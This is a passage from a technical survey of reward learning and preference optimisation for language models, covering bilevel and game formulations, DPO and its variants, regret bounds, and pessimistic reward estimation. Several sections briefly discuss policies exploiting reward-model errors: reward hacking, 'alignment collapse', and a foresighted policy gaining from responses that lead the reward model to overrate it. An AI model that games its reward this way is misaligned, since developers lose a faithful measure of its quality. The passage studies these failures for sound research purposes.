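One of the two main ways to solve the bilevel problem is to differentiate the follower's best response, which shows how the policy will react to a change in the reward. Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) do this in *PARL*. They prove that the error falls in proportion to 1/T after T steps, and report better results than earlier methods on robotics control tasks. Shen and colleagues object that this approach needs second derivatives and a strongly convex inner problem, and reinforcement learning over many steps does not generally provide that convexity.

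Their own method replaces the constraint with a penalty. A policy is optimal for r exactly when the shortfall between the best attainable value and its own value is zero. In the one-step setting with a KL penalty, this shortfall is β·KL(π, π_r). Shen and colleagues add λ times the shortfall to the leader's loss and minimise over the reward and the policy together. Each step has three parts:

1. With the reward fixed, run reinforcement learning to find an approximately optimal policy.
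2. Compute the penalty's gradient, which compares the average reward of that policy with the average reward of the current one.
3. Update the reward and the current policy.

The penalty pushes down the reward for responses that the optimal policy produces more often than the current policy does. The value term does the same for responses that the optimal policy produces more often than the baseline does.

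The multiplier λ has to be large for the constraint to hold closely. If the leader's loss stays between −1 and 1, Shen and colleagues' guarantee requires λ of about 200 to keep the shortfall below 0.01. Halving this tolerance doubles the required λ, and the number of steps grows slightly faster than λ. A second version, the Bellman penalty, measures the shortfall through the long-run value of each action, and its λ needs to grow only with the square root of 1/tolerance. Shen and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges and test it in simulations. Kang and Oh point out that convergence on the objective does not show how many comparisons are enough to learn a good policy.

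The policy can also lead, as in a method by Makar-Limanov and colleagues (2024) that Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) describe in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. The policy commits first, the reward model responds, and nested gradient updates serve as a heuristic solver. Either player can also lead in games that combine preferences with demonstrations. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) drops the reward model and makes both players policies.

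### Alternating updates and cycling

For the zero-sum game, the usual way to train two networks is to alternate between them:

1. Sample responses from the current policy.
2. Update the reward to fit the comparisons better and to lower the scores of those samples relative to the baseline's responses.
3. Update the policy to raise the new reward, less the KL penalty.
4. Repeat for K rounds and return the average of the rewards or policies.

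Kang and Oh give a version for control tasks. It starts from a uniformly random policy and a reward that maximises the likelihood of the comparisons. In each round it collects trajectories from the current policy and finds the reward under which this policy scores worst relative to the data, penalising rewards that depart from the initial fit. It then multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's estimated value. The output is an equal mixture of the policies from all the rounds.

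The two-action game shows why the averaging matters. Suppose each player gives a full best response to the other's last move. If the reward is (1, 0), the policy takes the first action. The reward player then switches to (0, 1), the policy switches to the second action, and the cycle repeats forever. The policy's average over rounds is the even split, even though no single round produces it.

The problem remains with smaller steps. Let the reward be (1/2 + u, 1/2 − u) and let the policy take the first action with probability 1/2 + v. The value is then 1/2 + 2uv, with a saddle point at u = v = 0. In a gradient step of size s, u falls by 2sv and v rises by 2su. If both players update at once, the squared distance from the saddle point, u² + v², grows by a factor of 1 + 4s² each round. At s = 0.1, the distance doubles in about 35 rounds. If the policy player instead updates after the reward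 player, using the new reward, (u, v) circles the saddle point without converging.

A KL penalty damps the cycle. Near the even split, the penalty is about 2βv², which pulls v back towards zero, so alternating updates spiral inwards. At s = 0.1, the swings shrink by about 2% per round when β = 0.1, but by only about 0.2% when β = 0.01. A smaller β therefore lets the policy gain more reward but slows convergence.

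### How low regret leads to a saddle point

Proofs that averaging works usually use regret. After K rounds, the reward player's regret is how far its total exceeds what the best single reward would have achieved against the same sequence of policies. The policy player's regret is how far its total falls short of what the best single policy would have achieved against the same sequence of rewards.

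Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use regret to bound the error of the averaged reward r̄. They work with the IRL game, which has demonstrations instead of a preference loss, but the argument carries over because the preference loss is convex. It has three steps:

- By convexity, the best value a policy can get against r̄ is at most the best average value a fixed policy can get against r₁, …, r_K. By definition, this is the average value actually played plus the policy player's regret divided by K.
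- The average value played equals the lowest average that a fixed reward could have achieved against π₁, …, π_K, plus the reward player's regret divided by K.
- That lowest average cannot exceed the min-max value, because the min-max reward holds every policy to at most that value.

Together these give

max over π of f(r̄, π) − min-max value ≤ (reward regret + policy regret)/K.

If the policy player can also mix policies, the same reasoning bounds how much either player could gain by deviating alone from the averaged pair. A small bound means the pair is close to a saddle point in value.

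If both regrets grow no faster than √K, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so cutting it by a factor of 10 can take 100 times as many rounds. The "fast rates" in the paper's title refer to the number of expert demonstrations, not rounds. Full best responses do not guarantee a small bound. In the two-action cycle, the policy scores 1 in every round, while a fixed reward of (1/2, 1/2) would have limited it to 1/2, so the reward player's regret is K/2. The policy player's regret is −K/2, because any fixed policy would have averaged only 1/2. The regrets cancel and the averages are correct only because the example is symmetric. If the second reward were (0, 2) instead of (0, 1), the regrets would be K and −K/2, and the bound would stay at 1/2 however long the game lasts. The averaged reward, (1/2, 1), would let a policy score 1, although the min-max value is 2/3.

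The √K rates need fairly strong assumptions. For the reward player, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume a convex class of bounded rewards that are linear in their parameters, so projected gradient descent suffices. For the policy player, they cite results for environments with finitely many states and actions, or with linear structure. Neither result covers a language model that updates all its weights by gradient descent. Averaging is also awkward for networks, because an exact average of K reward models requires running all K, and averaging their weights gives a different function. Keeping only the last reward model and policy takes less computation, but the regret bound doesn't apply to them.

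*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a learned simulator. The policy player looks for behaviour whose value in the simulator differs most from its value in the real environment, and the simulator player corrects the error. In continuous control tasks, the method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered most for policies. The paper presents the framework as applicable to reward hacking too. In preference training, the equivalent of checking a policy in the real environment would be collecting new human judgements, which is expensive.

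### Cost and a drifting reward

A solver that finds a nearly optimal policy for every new reward is the easiest to analyse, but it needs the most compute because it repeats the whole second stage of RLHF each time. Incremental updates avoid this nested loop, but each round still requires sampling from the language model and training two networks.

Progress is also harder to judge in joint training, because the scores in, say, rounds 10 and 20 come from different rewards. In two-stage training the reward is fixed, so a rising score at least means that the policy is doing better by the same standard. When training jointly, a developer needs a fixed outside measure, such as human judgements or a gold reward model that takes no part in training.

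Gauthier and colleagues study a more serious form of drift, in iterative RLHF. Developers collect new feedback on the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model on it and then continue training the policy. If the reward model trains nearly to convergence between policy updates, the policy is in effect the leader of a Stackelberg game. Standard algorithms still treat the reward model as fixed, so they omit the indirect part of the gradient, which the paper calls the parameter-steering term.

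The paper shows that including this term amounts to adding a correction to each response's score. If the reward model learns by minimising squared error, the correction is the true quality minus the fitted score, multiplied by a factor that measures how much raising the response's score would raise the policy's average score. When the factor is positive, the correction lowers the scores of overrated responses and raises those of underrated ones. Without it, the policy learns to produce overrated responses. Retraining the reward model on these responses can reinforce its errors instead of removing them, which Gauthier and colleagues call alignment collapse. In their experiments with small networks, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality.

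Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an approximation of the missing term as a penalty during policy training. The approximation uses only first derivatives, since the exact term would require inverting a matrix with a row for every parameter of the reward model. Foresight carries a risk, because the policy, as leader, maximises the score it will receive from the retrained reward model and so also gains from responses that would lead that model to overrate it. The correction favours true quality only if the feedback is accurate and the factor has the right sign.

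### Joint training of language models

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023), an early attempt to play the game with language models, alternates between training the language model for one epoch and the reward model for one epoch. The language model is trained to raise its expected reward, and the reward model is trained to score high-quality "golden" responses further above the language model's own. This is the value term with the golden responses as the baseline. A KL regulariser on each player limits overfitting.

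*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates both the policy and the reward model in every training step, on mathematics problems. The policy generates several solutions to a problem, and the reward model scores them using the reference answer. The policy then shifts towards solutions that score above the group's average. For the reward update, a rule-based checker selects a correct solution, and a second language model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer. The reward model trains on this pair with the logistic loss used in preference learning.

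The design depends on the checker being reliable when it accepts an answer. On a test set, 345 of the 360 answers it accepted were correct (96%), but it accepted only 345 of the 549 correct answers (63%). The reward model can therefore learn from the answers the checker accepts and still give credit to correct answers whose format the checker misses. Before joint training began, the reward model had been trained on 58,700 labelled solutions and reached 89.42% accuracy on the benchmark VerifyBench.

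With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Hong and colleagues report a 0.54% gain in average accuracy, less reward hacking, and better results than training with either the rules alone or a fixed reward model. The gain is small, and it is only indirect evidence for the min-max game because the labels come from rules, not human preferences, and the reward update has no term that lowers the policy's value. The algorithm also resets the reference policy to the current policy at every iteration, so the KL penalty limits each step but not the total distance from the starting model.

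Gauthier and colleagues come closer to the preference setting by extending their analysis to pairwise comparisons. They test foresighted policy optimisation with Llama-3.2-1B, a model of about 1 billion parameters, and find that it prevents alignment collapse and gives better-aligned responses than standard iterative RLHF. This supports accounting for how the reward model changes in response to the policy, but in a game where the reward model is trained to be accurate rather than to lower the policy's value. At these model sizes, the experiments favour updating the reward model during training but do not isolate the effect of making it an opponent.

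## Direct preference optimization: removing the reward player

Joint training needs a reward network, a policy network and a steady supply of samples from the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains only the policy and doesn't need to sample from it during training. It trains the policy with the loss that would otherwise train a reward model.

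### Deriving the loss

The derivation has four steps.

1. Solve the policy player's problem for a fixed reward r. As the background section showed, the best response is π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x).
2. Take logarithms and solve for the reward: r(x, y) = β·log(π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β·log Z(x).
3. Subtract the rewards of the two responses in a recorded comparison. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β·log Z(x) cancels: r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β·log(π_r(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β·log(π_r(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)).
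4. Put this difference into the preference loss, and replace π_r with the policy π that is being trained.

The result is the DPO loss:

L_DPO(π) = − average of log σ(β·log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β·log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x))).

The quantity β·log(π/π_ref) is called the implicit reward. The cancellation in step 3 makes the method practical, because Z is a sum with too many terms to compute.

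Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the other response −38. Log-probabilities this low are normal because a response's probability is the product of many token probabilities. After some training, the policy gives them −37 and −39. The log-ratios are then 3 and −1, and with β = 0.1 the implicit rewards are 0.3 and −0.1. Their difference is 0.4, so the predicted probability that annotators choose the preferred response is σ(0.4) ≈ 0.60, and the loss is −log 0.60 ≈ 0.51. At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so every implicit reward is 0 and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69.

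A gradient step raises log π(y_w | x) and lowers log π(y_l | x), both with weight β·σ(−0.4) ≈ 0.04. The factor σ(−0.4) is the probability, under the implicit reward, that the annotator would prefer y_l. Pairs in which y_w already has a much higher implicit reward than y_l therefore have little effect on the policy.

### DPO's place in the game

Write r_π for the implicit reward of a policy π, and suppose the reward player may choose only rewards of this form. The sum Z for r_π is

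Σ_y π_ref(y | x)·π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) = Σ_y π(y | x) = 1,

provided that π gives only responses π_ref can also produce. The value of the best response, β·log Z, is then 0, and the reward player's objective becomes

L(r_π) − η·E_base r_π.

When η = 0, only L(r_π) remains, which is the DPO loss. The policy player has nothing left to choose, because the best response to r_π is π itself. When η > 0, the second term rewards the policy for imitating the baseline, an addition to DPO that the next section examines.

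Because η is exactly 0, nothing selects among rewards that fit the comparisons equally well. In the three-response example, DPO fixes the ratio of a to b at 3 to 1 but does not determine the probability of c.

### What step 4 drops

In steps 1 to 3, π_r is a policy that is optimal for some reward. Zeng and colleagues write this as a bilevel problem. They minimise the preference loss over rewards, subject to the policy being the best response to the reward. Step 4 drops this constraint and allows any policy the network can represent.

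This enlarges the set of solutions. A theorem in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) states that every policy two-stage training can produce also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss cannot come from two-stage training. Zeng and colleagues reproduce the example, which has three responses and one comparison, in which a beat b.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
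| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two-stage training | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO | α | 0 | 1 − α |

Here 0 < α ≤ 1. The DPO loss is −log σ(β·log(π(a)/π(b))), which reaches its minimum of 0 when π(b) = 0, however much probability c receives. In two-stage training, giving any probability to c would make the KL penalty infinite, because the reference policy never produces c.

The example depends on that zero. If π_ref gives every response a positive probability, any policy that also does so is optimal for its own implicit reward, because substituting r_π into the formula of step 1 gives back π. The dropped constraint then excludes very little, unless the reward class is narrow. For example, if the reference probabilities of a, b and c are 0.4995, 0.4995 and 0.001, two-stage training can produce a policy that splits its probability evenly between a and c. It does so if the reward model scores c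 above a by 6.2·β and b far below both. At β = 0.1, the gap between c and a is only 0.62, and the comparison contains no evidence against such a gap. Language models give every token a positive probability, so the case without a zero is the realistic one.

In practice, the methods differ in how they arrive at one of the many policies that fit. The next table uses β = 1 and a reference policy with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1.

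| | a | b | c | DPO loss | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0 |
| First trained policy | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.33 |
| Second trained policy | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 1.79 |

Both trained policies make a nine times as likely as b, so they have the same loss, but the second has cut the probability of the preferred response from 0.45 to 0.09. Two-stage training would produce the second policy only if the reward model scored c about 3.8 points above a, because the KL penalty applies to the policy's own samples and a higher reward is needed to offset it. In DPO, the probability of c changes as a by-product of the updates to a and b, because all three probabilities depend on the same parameters. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Fisch and colleagues that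 DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinite magnitude, often with near-zero probability even for preferred responses.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that developers should not use DPO when the comparisons cover the possible responses poorly. But in two-stage training, the reward model also has to extrapolate to responses that nobody compared. The advice is sound if a reward model extrapolates more accurately than a policy trained on the same data, a question that the experiments later in this section address.

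### When annotators always agree

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, confirm that the best DPO policy and the best two-stage policy are identical if the Bradley–Terry model holds. They also point out a weakness of both methods. If annotators always prefer a to b, the best-fitting reward difference is infinite, so the optimal policy never produces b, however large the KL coefficient β is.

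Small samples make this common. If 80% of people prefer a to b, three annotators will all choose a about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). When a dataset contains only one judgement per pair, the observed preference is always 0% or 100%.

Azar and colleagues argue that two-stage training suffers less from this problem in practice because the reward model underfits. Regularisation keeps its scores finite, so the second stage can still trade them off against the KL penalty. DPO has no separate reward model to protect it in this way. But they acknowledge that stopping DPO early has a similar effect, so this is a fairly weak reason to keep a reward player. Still, two methods with the same exact solution can behave differently when training stops before reaching it.

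Their own remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability that annotators prefer a response. This probability cannot exceed 1, whereas the log-odds that DPO in effect maximises grow without limit as the probability approaches 1. The resulting IPO loss pushes the implicit reward difference towards a finite target.

### Other convex losses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, show that DPO and IPO belong to one family. Fitting a reward to comparisons is a classification problem, in which the reward difference predicts which response won. Statisticians have many loss functions for such problems. Any convex function f that slopes downwards at 0 can replace the logistic loss, and steps 1 to 3 then turn it into a loss on the policy:

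average of f(z), where z = r_π(x, y_w) − r_π(x, y_l).

Tang and colleagues extend the exact equivalence to this family. A policy that minimises the direct loss is also the optimal KL-regularised policy for a reward that minimises the reward-learning loss defined by the same f.

The choice of f determines that reward. The last two columns of the table below give the implicit reward difference between a and b that minimises each loss, at two levels of annotator agreement.

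| f(z) | Method | a always preferred | a preferred 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(1 + e^(−z)) | DPO | no finite minimum | 1.10 |
| (z − 1)² | IPO | 1 | 0.5 |
| max(0, 1 − z) | SLiC | any value from 1 up | 1 |
| e^(−z) | none when the paper appeared | no finite minimum | 0.55 |

Suppose there are two responses, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and β = 1. If annotators always prefer one response, IPO gives it a probability of σ(1) ≈ 0.73, while DPO pushes its probability towards 1. The drawback is that IPO's reward differences no longer match the Bradley–Terry model. If 75% of annotators prefer one response, IPO gives it a probability of 0.62, while DPO gives it 0.75.

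Tang and colleagues also study what replaces the KL penalty in these losses. When π is still close to π_ref, each loss is approximately a term that favours the preferred response plus a penalty proportional to the average of z². The ratio f″(0)/|f′(0)| measures the strength of this penalty. It is 1/2 for DPO and 1 for IPO, so switching from DPO to IPO requires about half the β for the same effect early in training. For SLiC it is 0, because the loss is a straight line until z reaches 1.

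The penalty on z² is weaker than a KL penalty. It depends only on responses in the dataset, and it is 0 whenever the policy changes the probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same factor. A policy could therefore halve the probability of every response in the dataset and move the freed probability to other responses without increasing the penalty above 0.

Tang and colleagues ran experiments modelled on those of Gao and colleagues. With every loss they tried, quality first rose and then fell as training moved the policy away from its starting point. Once they had tuned β for each loss, the trade-off between quality and distance from the starting point was similar across losses, including on a summarisation task. Changing f is therefore a way to handle near-unanimous preferences, but it doesn't help with poor coverage.

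### A dispute about the reference policy

Yang and colleagues reject the claim that DPO and two-stage training are always equivalent. They argue that the derivation tacitly assumes the optimal policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other. This assumption fails if the reference policy favours the other response strongly enough. In their account, DPO then optimises an advantage relative to π_ref, which is not what RLHF optimises.

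In a small example that tests this, the reference policy chooses *a* with probability 0.1 and *b* with probability 0.9, annotators prefer *a* 75% of the time, and β = 1. The fitted reward difference is log 3, so two-stage training weights *a* by 0.1·3 = 0.3 and *b* by 0.9, and *a* gets probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9) = 0.25. The DPO loss is lowest when σ(log(π(*a*)/π(*b*)) − log(0.1/0.9)) = 0.75, which requires π(*a*)/π(*b*) = 1/3, so *a* also gets probability 0.25. The two methods agree even though the tacit assumption is false here, because steps 1 to 4 don't use it.

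The paper does show that both methods can fit the preferences perfectly and still produce the worse response most of the time. A smaller β helps; at β = 0.1, both methods produce response a with probability above 0.999.

Yang and colleagues also describe a practical problem in which the loss falls while the policy still favours the worse response. The DPO gradient shrinks as the implicit reward difference grows. For long responses, the reference policy might make the worse response e^50 times as likely as the better one. With β = 0.1, the gradient weight would then fall to σ(−5) ≈ 0.007, about 1% of its initial value, by the time the policy gave the two responses equal probability. Two-stage training has a form of the same problem, since the fitted reward gap would have to exceed 5 before the policy favoured the better response.

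Their alternative, constrained preference optimization, adds terms that push the policy to give the response annotators preferred a higher probability than the one they rejected, regardless of the reference policy. They report state-of-the-art results on standard benchmarks. This changes the goal from improving on π_ref to matching the annotators' ranking, which a developer who trusts π_ref less may well want.

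### Many steps: a Q-function in place of the reward

DPO treats the whole response as one action. In robotics, annotators usually compare short segments of behaviour, and each segment contains many actions whose consequences depend on the environment. *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) removes the reward model in this setting too.

They use the Q-function. Q(s, a) is the average total future reward after taking action a in state s and then following the policy, and V(s) is the value of the state before the action is chosen. Rewards t steps ahead count with weight γ^t, where γ is below 1. The two functions satisfy

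Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·(average of V(s′) over next states s′).

Moving the last term to the left-hand side gives the reward in terms of Q:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ·(average of V(s′)).

For a fixed policy, Q-functions and rewards correspond one-to-one, so training can adjust Q without storing r.

The algorithm, inverse preference learning (IPL), repeats two updates. The first computes the rewards that Q implies, adds them up over each segment, puts the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts Q so that the formula better predicts the recorded choices. The second adjusts V so that the policy behind it moves towards the optimal one for the current Q. Once Q and V have converged, a formula like that for π_r gives the policy.

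IPL also needs a penalty on the squared size of the implied rewards. If the segments have equal length, adding a positive constant to every reward raises Q without changing the predicted preferences, so Q can grow indefinitely without the penalty. Removing the penalty cut the average score from 57.6 to 13.8 on a task where a robot picks up a can, and from 59.9 to 4.9 on a simulated walking task.

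DPO follows when there is only one step. There is no next state, so V(s′) disappears and Q equals r. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(Q/β), which is the formula in step 1. If both responses start from the same prompt, log Z cancels as before.

The same algebra explains why DPO works for language models even if each token counts as an action. With a KL penalty and no discounting (γ = 1), the optimal policy satisfies Q(s, a) = β·log(π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) + V(s). Adding a token leads to exactly one next state, so the reward for step t is

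β·log(π(a_t | s_t)/π_ref(a_t | s_t)) + V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1}).

When we add these up over a response, each intermediate V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the value of the prompt and the value after the final token remain. The prompt's value is the same for both responses and the final value is zero, so the difference between the responses is again the one in the DPO loss. Two robot segments that start in different states do not share a starting value, and they may end in states with different values. These values don't cancel, so an algorithm has to learn V, as IPL does.

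Hejna and Sadigh tested IPL on eight control tasks with human preferences. They compared it with their own version of the standard method, which first learns a reward network and then applies the same reinforcement-learning algorithm. They describe IPL as equal or better on six tasks, but this counts near-ties. The standard method had a higher average score on six of the eight, including a hopping task where the gap was wide (103.0 against 74.5). In these tests, removing the reward player made training simpler and more consistent. IPL used about 20% fewer parameters, and its standard deviation between training runs averaged 4.8, compared with 8.2 for the standard method.

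### When direct and two-stage training coincide

Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO would generalise to unfamiliar responses compared with a separate reward model. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask more broadly what two-stage training could add. The reward model learns from the same comparisons as DPO, and the responses it later scores carry no new human judgements, so the extra stage can lose information from the data but cannot add any.

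Their main theorem makes this precise. Start without a reference policy, and let the second stage maximise expected reward plus the policy's entropy, which is a measure of how spread out its choices are. Suppose the reward class consists of the functions log π(y | x), one for each policy π in the policy class. The proof is short:

- Fitting the reward means finding the π̂ whose log-probabilities best predict the comparisons. Direct training solves the same problem.
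- The second stage looks for the policy proportional to exp(r). For r = log π̂, that policy is π̂ itself.

Two-stage training therefore finds the same policy as direct training, whatever the size or coverage of the dataset. Swamy and colleagues prove the corresponding result for DPO with a reference policy, under the further assumption that the policy class contains the best policies overall. Both results also require exact optimisation.

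This is the case of the game where the reward player's class contains exactly the implicit rewards of the available policies and η is 0. A separate reward player can change the outcome only if its class is different, training is inexact, or η is positive.

### Why two-stage training often does better

In practice, results have not matched the theorem. Rafailov and colleagues first reported that DPO, with almost no tuning, performed as well as or better than methods based on PPO, the usual second-stage algorithm. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* found the opposite in 2024. On a dataset of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answer in 42% of cases and the DPO model's in 30%, with 28% ties. In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues still cite this result in judging that reinforcement learning appears necessary to get the best performance from a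 language model.

Such comparisons change several things at once, because PPO and DPO are different optimisers as well as different uses of the data. Swamy and colleagues therefore used the DPO loss in both arms of their experiment. The task was to summarise Reddit posts, with models from the Pythia family. Both arms started from the same fine-tuned model, used the same human comparisons and took the same number of gradient steps:

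- **Offline:** train the policy on the human comparisons with DPO.
- **Online:** train a reward model on those comparisons, sample 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, and apply DPO to the pair with the highest and lowest scores.

GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the online arm won by a wide margin. When the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller fractions of the data, the gap in win rate stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, even though the reward model had seen no additional human feedback.

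They then tested several explanations.

| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training regularises the policy better | Use the same regulariser in both arms | The gap remained |
| Extra samples make optimisation easier | Nearly triple the number of prompts for online training | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models benefit more from varied data | Use only samples from the fine-tuned model, with GPT-4o's labels | Online training still improved the DPO policy |
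| Reward models generalise better to new responses | Use each kind of reward to choose the best of n samples | Separate reward models did best and DPO's implicit reward did worst |

The last result supports the explanation. The same ranking appeared on ordinary held-out comparisons, so the separate reward model was better even on familiar data. It is still unclear why, if it has the same architecture, starting point and training set as the policy.

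Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a response is often simpler than producing one. In a maze, for example, comparing a few routes that reach the exit with routes that fail is enough to learn that reaching the exit is good, but a policy needs the right direction in every cell. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. The first stage can then find a simple reward, and the second stage only has to search policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas direct training searches all policies.

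IPL replaces the reward with a Q-function, and DPO replaces it with a policy. A Q-function contains the same information as the reward, as Hejna and Sadigh say, but it may be much harder to learn. Exponentiating and normalising a Q-function gives a policy, but getting a Q-function from a reward requires working out the long-term consequences of every action, which is the whole reinforcement-learning problem. DPO has to learn the result of that calculation directly from the comparisons.

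Three further experiments test the proposal. In the first, reward models much smaller than the policy were nearly as good at selecting summaries as reward models of the policy's size, and larger ones did no better. This is the most direct evidence that judging summaries is the easier task.

The second experiment used two-word summaries, so that writing a summary would be about as simple as judging one. Online training improved the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. This is expected under the proposal, but very short summaries also leave less room for any method to gain an advantage.

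In the third, the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary appears in the same order in the generated one. To predict this score, a reward model would have to encode the reference summary for every prompt, and a policy with that information could copy the summary. Online training did not improve the score, while another pass of offline DPO raised it slightly. This result is also consistent with the proposal, but so is any theory in which online training depends on an accurate reward model.

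With unlimited human comparisons, two-stage training should lose its advantage, because the data would determine the right policy everywhere. The steady gap across dataset sizes is consistent with this if summarisation needs far more comparisons than the dataset contains, but does not confirm it. The experiments cover one task and include no direct measurement of how complex the learned rewards and policies are. Swamy and colleagues expect larger gaps on tasks that need long-range planning, such as those of AI agents.

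The winning method combines the two approaches by keeping DPO's loss and using a separate reward model to label fresh responses. That reward model minimises only the preference loss (η = 0). The gain of 10 to 12 points is therefore evidence that having a reward player helps, but the experiment did not test whether including the policy's value in the reward player's objective would increase the gain.

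## Pessimism and optimism: which way the value term pushes the reward

The value term has had a plus sign so far, so among rewards that fit the comparisons about equally well, the reward player prefers those that give the best policy a low value. This pessimism suits training on a fixed dataset, where nobody can check whether an unfamiliar response deserves its high score. With a minus sign, the reward player prefers rewards that give the best policy a high value. This optimism suits online training, where annotators can soon compare the responses that those rewards score highly.

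### The worst reward that still fits

The first pessimistic methods for preference data used a hard limit instead of a weighted value term. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) studied rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. They proved that the fitted weights approach the true ones as the number of comparisons n grows, if one measures the error only in directions that the comparisons test. But on some problems that satisfy a coverage assumption, a policy that always picks the response with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however large n is. Under the same assumption, the loss of a pessimistic version shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

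For example, suppose the true rewards of a, b and c are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset has 1,000 comparisons of a with b but only one of c with b. Half the time, c wins that comparison. When it does, the best-fitting r(c) is the highest value the reward class allows, so the policy picks c instead of a and loses 1 in reward. The expected loss is about 0.5, and more comparisons of a with b don't reduce it.

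The pessimistic rule forms a confidence set from all rewards whose total log-likelihood is within a margin ζ of the best fit. It scores each policy by its lowest value, relative to a baseline, under any reward in the set, and chooses the policy with the highest score. Suppose that ζ = 3, the baseline always answers b, and a won 731 of its 1,000 comparisons. The best fit puts a above b by 1.00, and the least favourable reward in the set still puts a above b by 0.83. The least favourable reward for c puts it below b by 2.95, because a single win is weak evidence, so the rule chooses a.

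*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extended the rule to general reward classes, including neural networks, and to rewards that score a whole trajectory. The number of comparisons its algorithm needs to match any target policy that the data cover grows polynomially with the desired accuracy.

The difficulty is computing the least favourable reward. For the linear rewards of Zhu and colleagues, the confidence set is an ellipsoid around the fitted weights θ̂. Let v be the difference between the average features of the policy's responses and those of the baseline's. The lowest value in the set is then

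θ̂·v − ξ·√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v),

where ξ is the size of the ellipsoid and Σ records how often the comparisons tested each direction. The second term is large for policies that differ from the baseline in directions with little data.

No such formula exists for a neural network. The weights that fit nearly as well as the best ones form an irregular region in a space that can have billions of dimensions, and the algorithm would have to search this region again for every policy it considers. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that this step is computationally hard in general. Kang and Oh point out that unknown environment dynamics add a third level of search, over models of the environment.

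*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) subtracts an explicit uncertainty penalty from the estimated value and proves that the result is a lower bound on the true value. The difficulty remains because the penalty for a trajectory is the largest difference between any two rewards in the confidence set on that trajectory.

### Replacing the limit with a penalty

The standard way to handle a hard constraint, such as the limit on the preference loss, is with a Lagrange multiplier. The reward player then minimises the policy's value plus a multiple of the loss. If this multiple is 1/η, multiplying by η gives L(r) plus η times the value, which is the reward player's objective in the game. Zhan and colleagues suggest this as the practical form of their algorithm, and Liu and colleagues later proved a guarantee for a version with a KL penalty.

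As an earlier section noted, a given η corresponds to a different margin for each policy. The next table illustrates this with the example of 1,001 comparisons. It gives the least favourable reward differences for two fixed policies, one that always answers a and one that always answers c. The weight on the value is N·η when the loss is a sum over N comparisons.

| Rule | r(a) − r(b), policy a | r(c) − r(b), policy c |
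|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 1.00 | upper limit |
| Confidence set, ζ = 3 | 0.83 | −2.95 |
| Penalty, N·η = 0.95 | 1.00 | −2.94 |
| Penalty, N·η = √N ≈ 31.6 | 0.84 | lower limit |

In the third row, the reward player reduces the log-likelihood by 3.0 when it lowers r(c) but by only 0.002 when it lowers r(a). In the last row, r(c) falls as far as the reward class allows. The loss from one comparison changes at a rate of at most 1, so a single comparison cannot keep r(c) from falling once N·η exceeds 1. All three pessimistic rules still choose a. When N·η is large, the penalty lowers r(c) further than the confidence set does, but a developer can compute the penalty with ordinary gradient steps.

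### Regularized preference optimization

Liu and colleagues turn the pessimistic game into a loss on the policy alone, which they call regularized preference optimization (RPO). They start from the reward player's objective against a best response, L(r) + η·[β·log Z − E_base r], and substitute r = β·log(π_r/π_ref) + β·log Z, as in DPO.

1. L(r) becomes the DPO loss.
2. In the bracket, E_base r becomes β·E_base log(π_r/π_ref) + β·log Z. The two log Z terms cancel, which leaves −β·E_base log(π_r/π_ref).
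3. Drop the part of the bracket that contains π_ref, which is the same for every policy, and replace π_r with the policy π that is being trained.

The result is

L_RPO(π) = L_DPO(π) + ηβ·E_base[−log π(y | x)].

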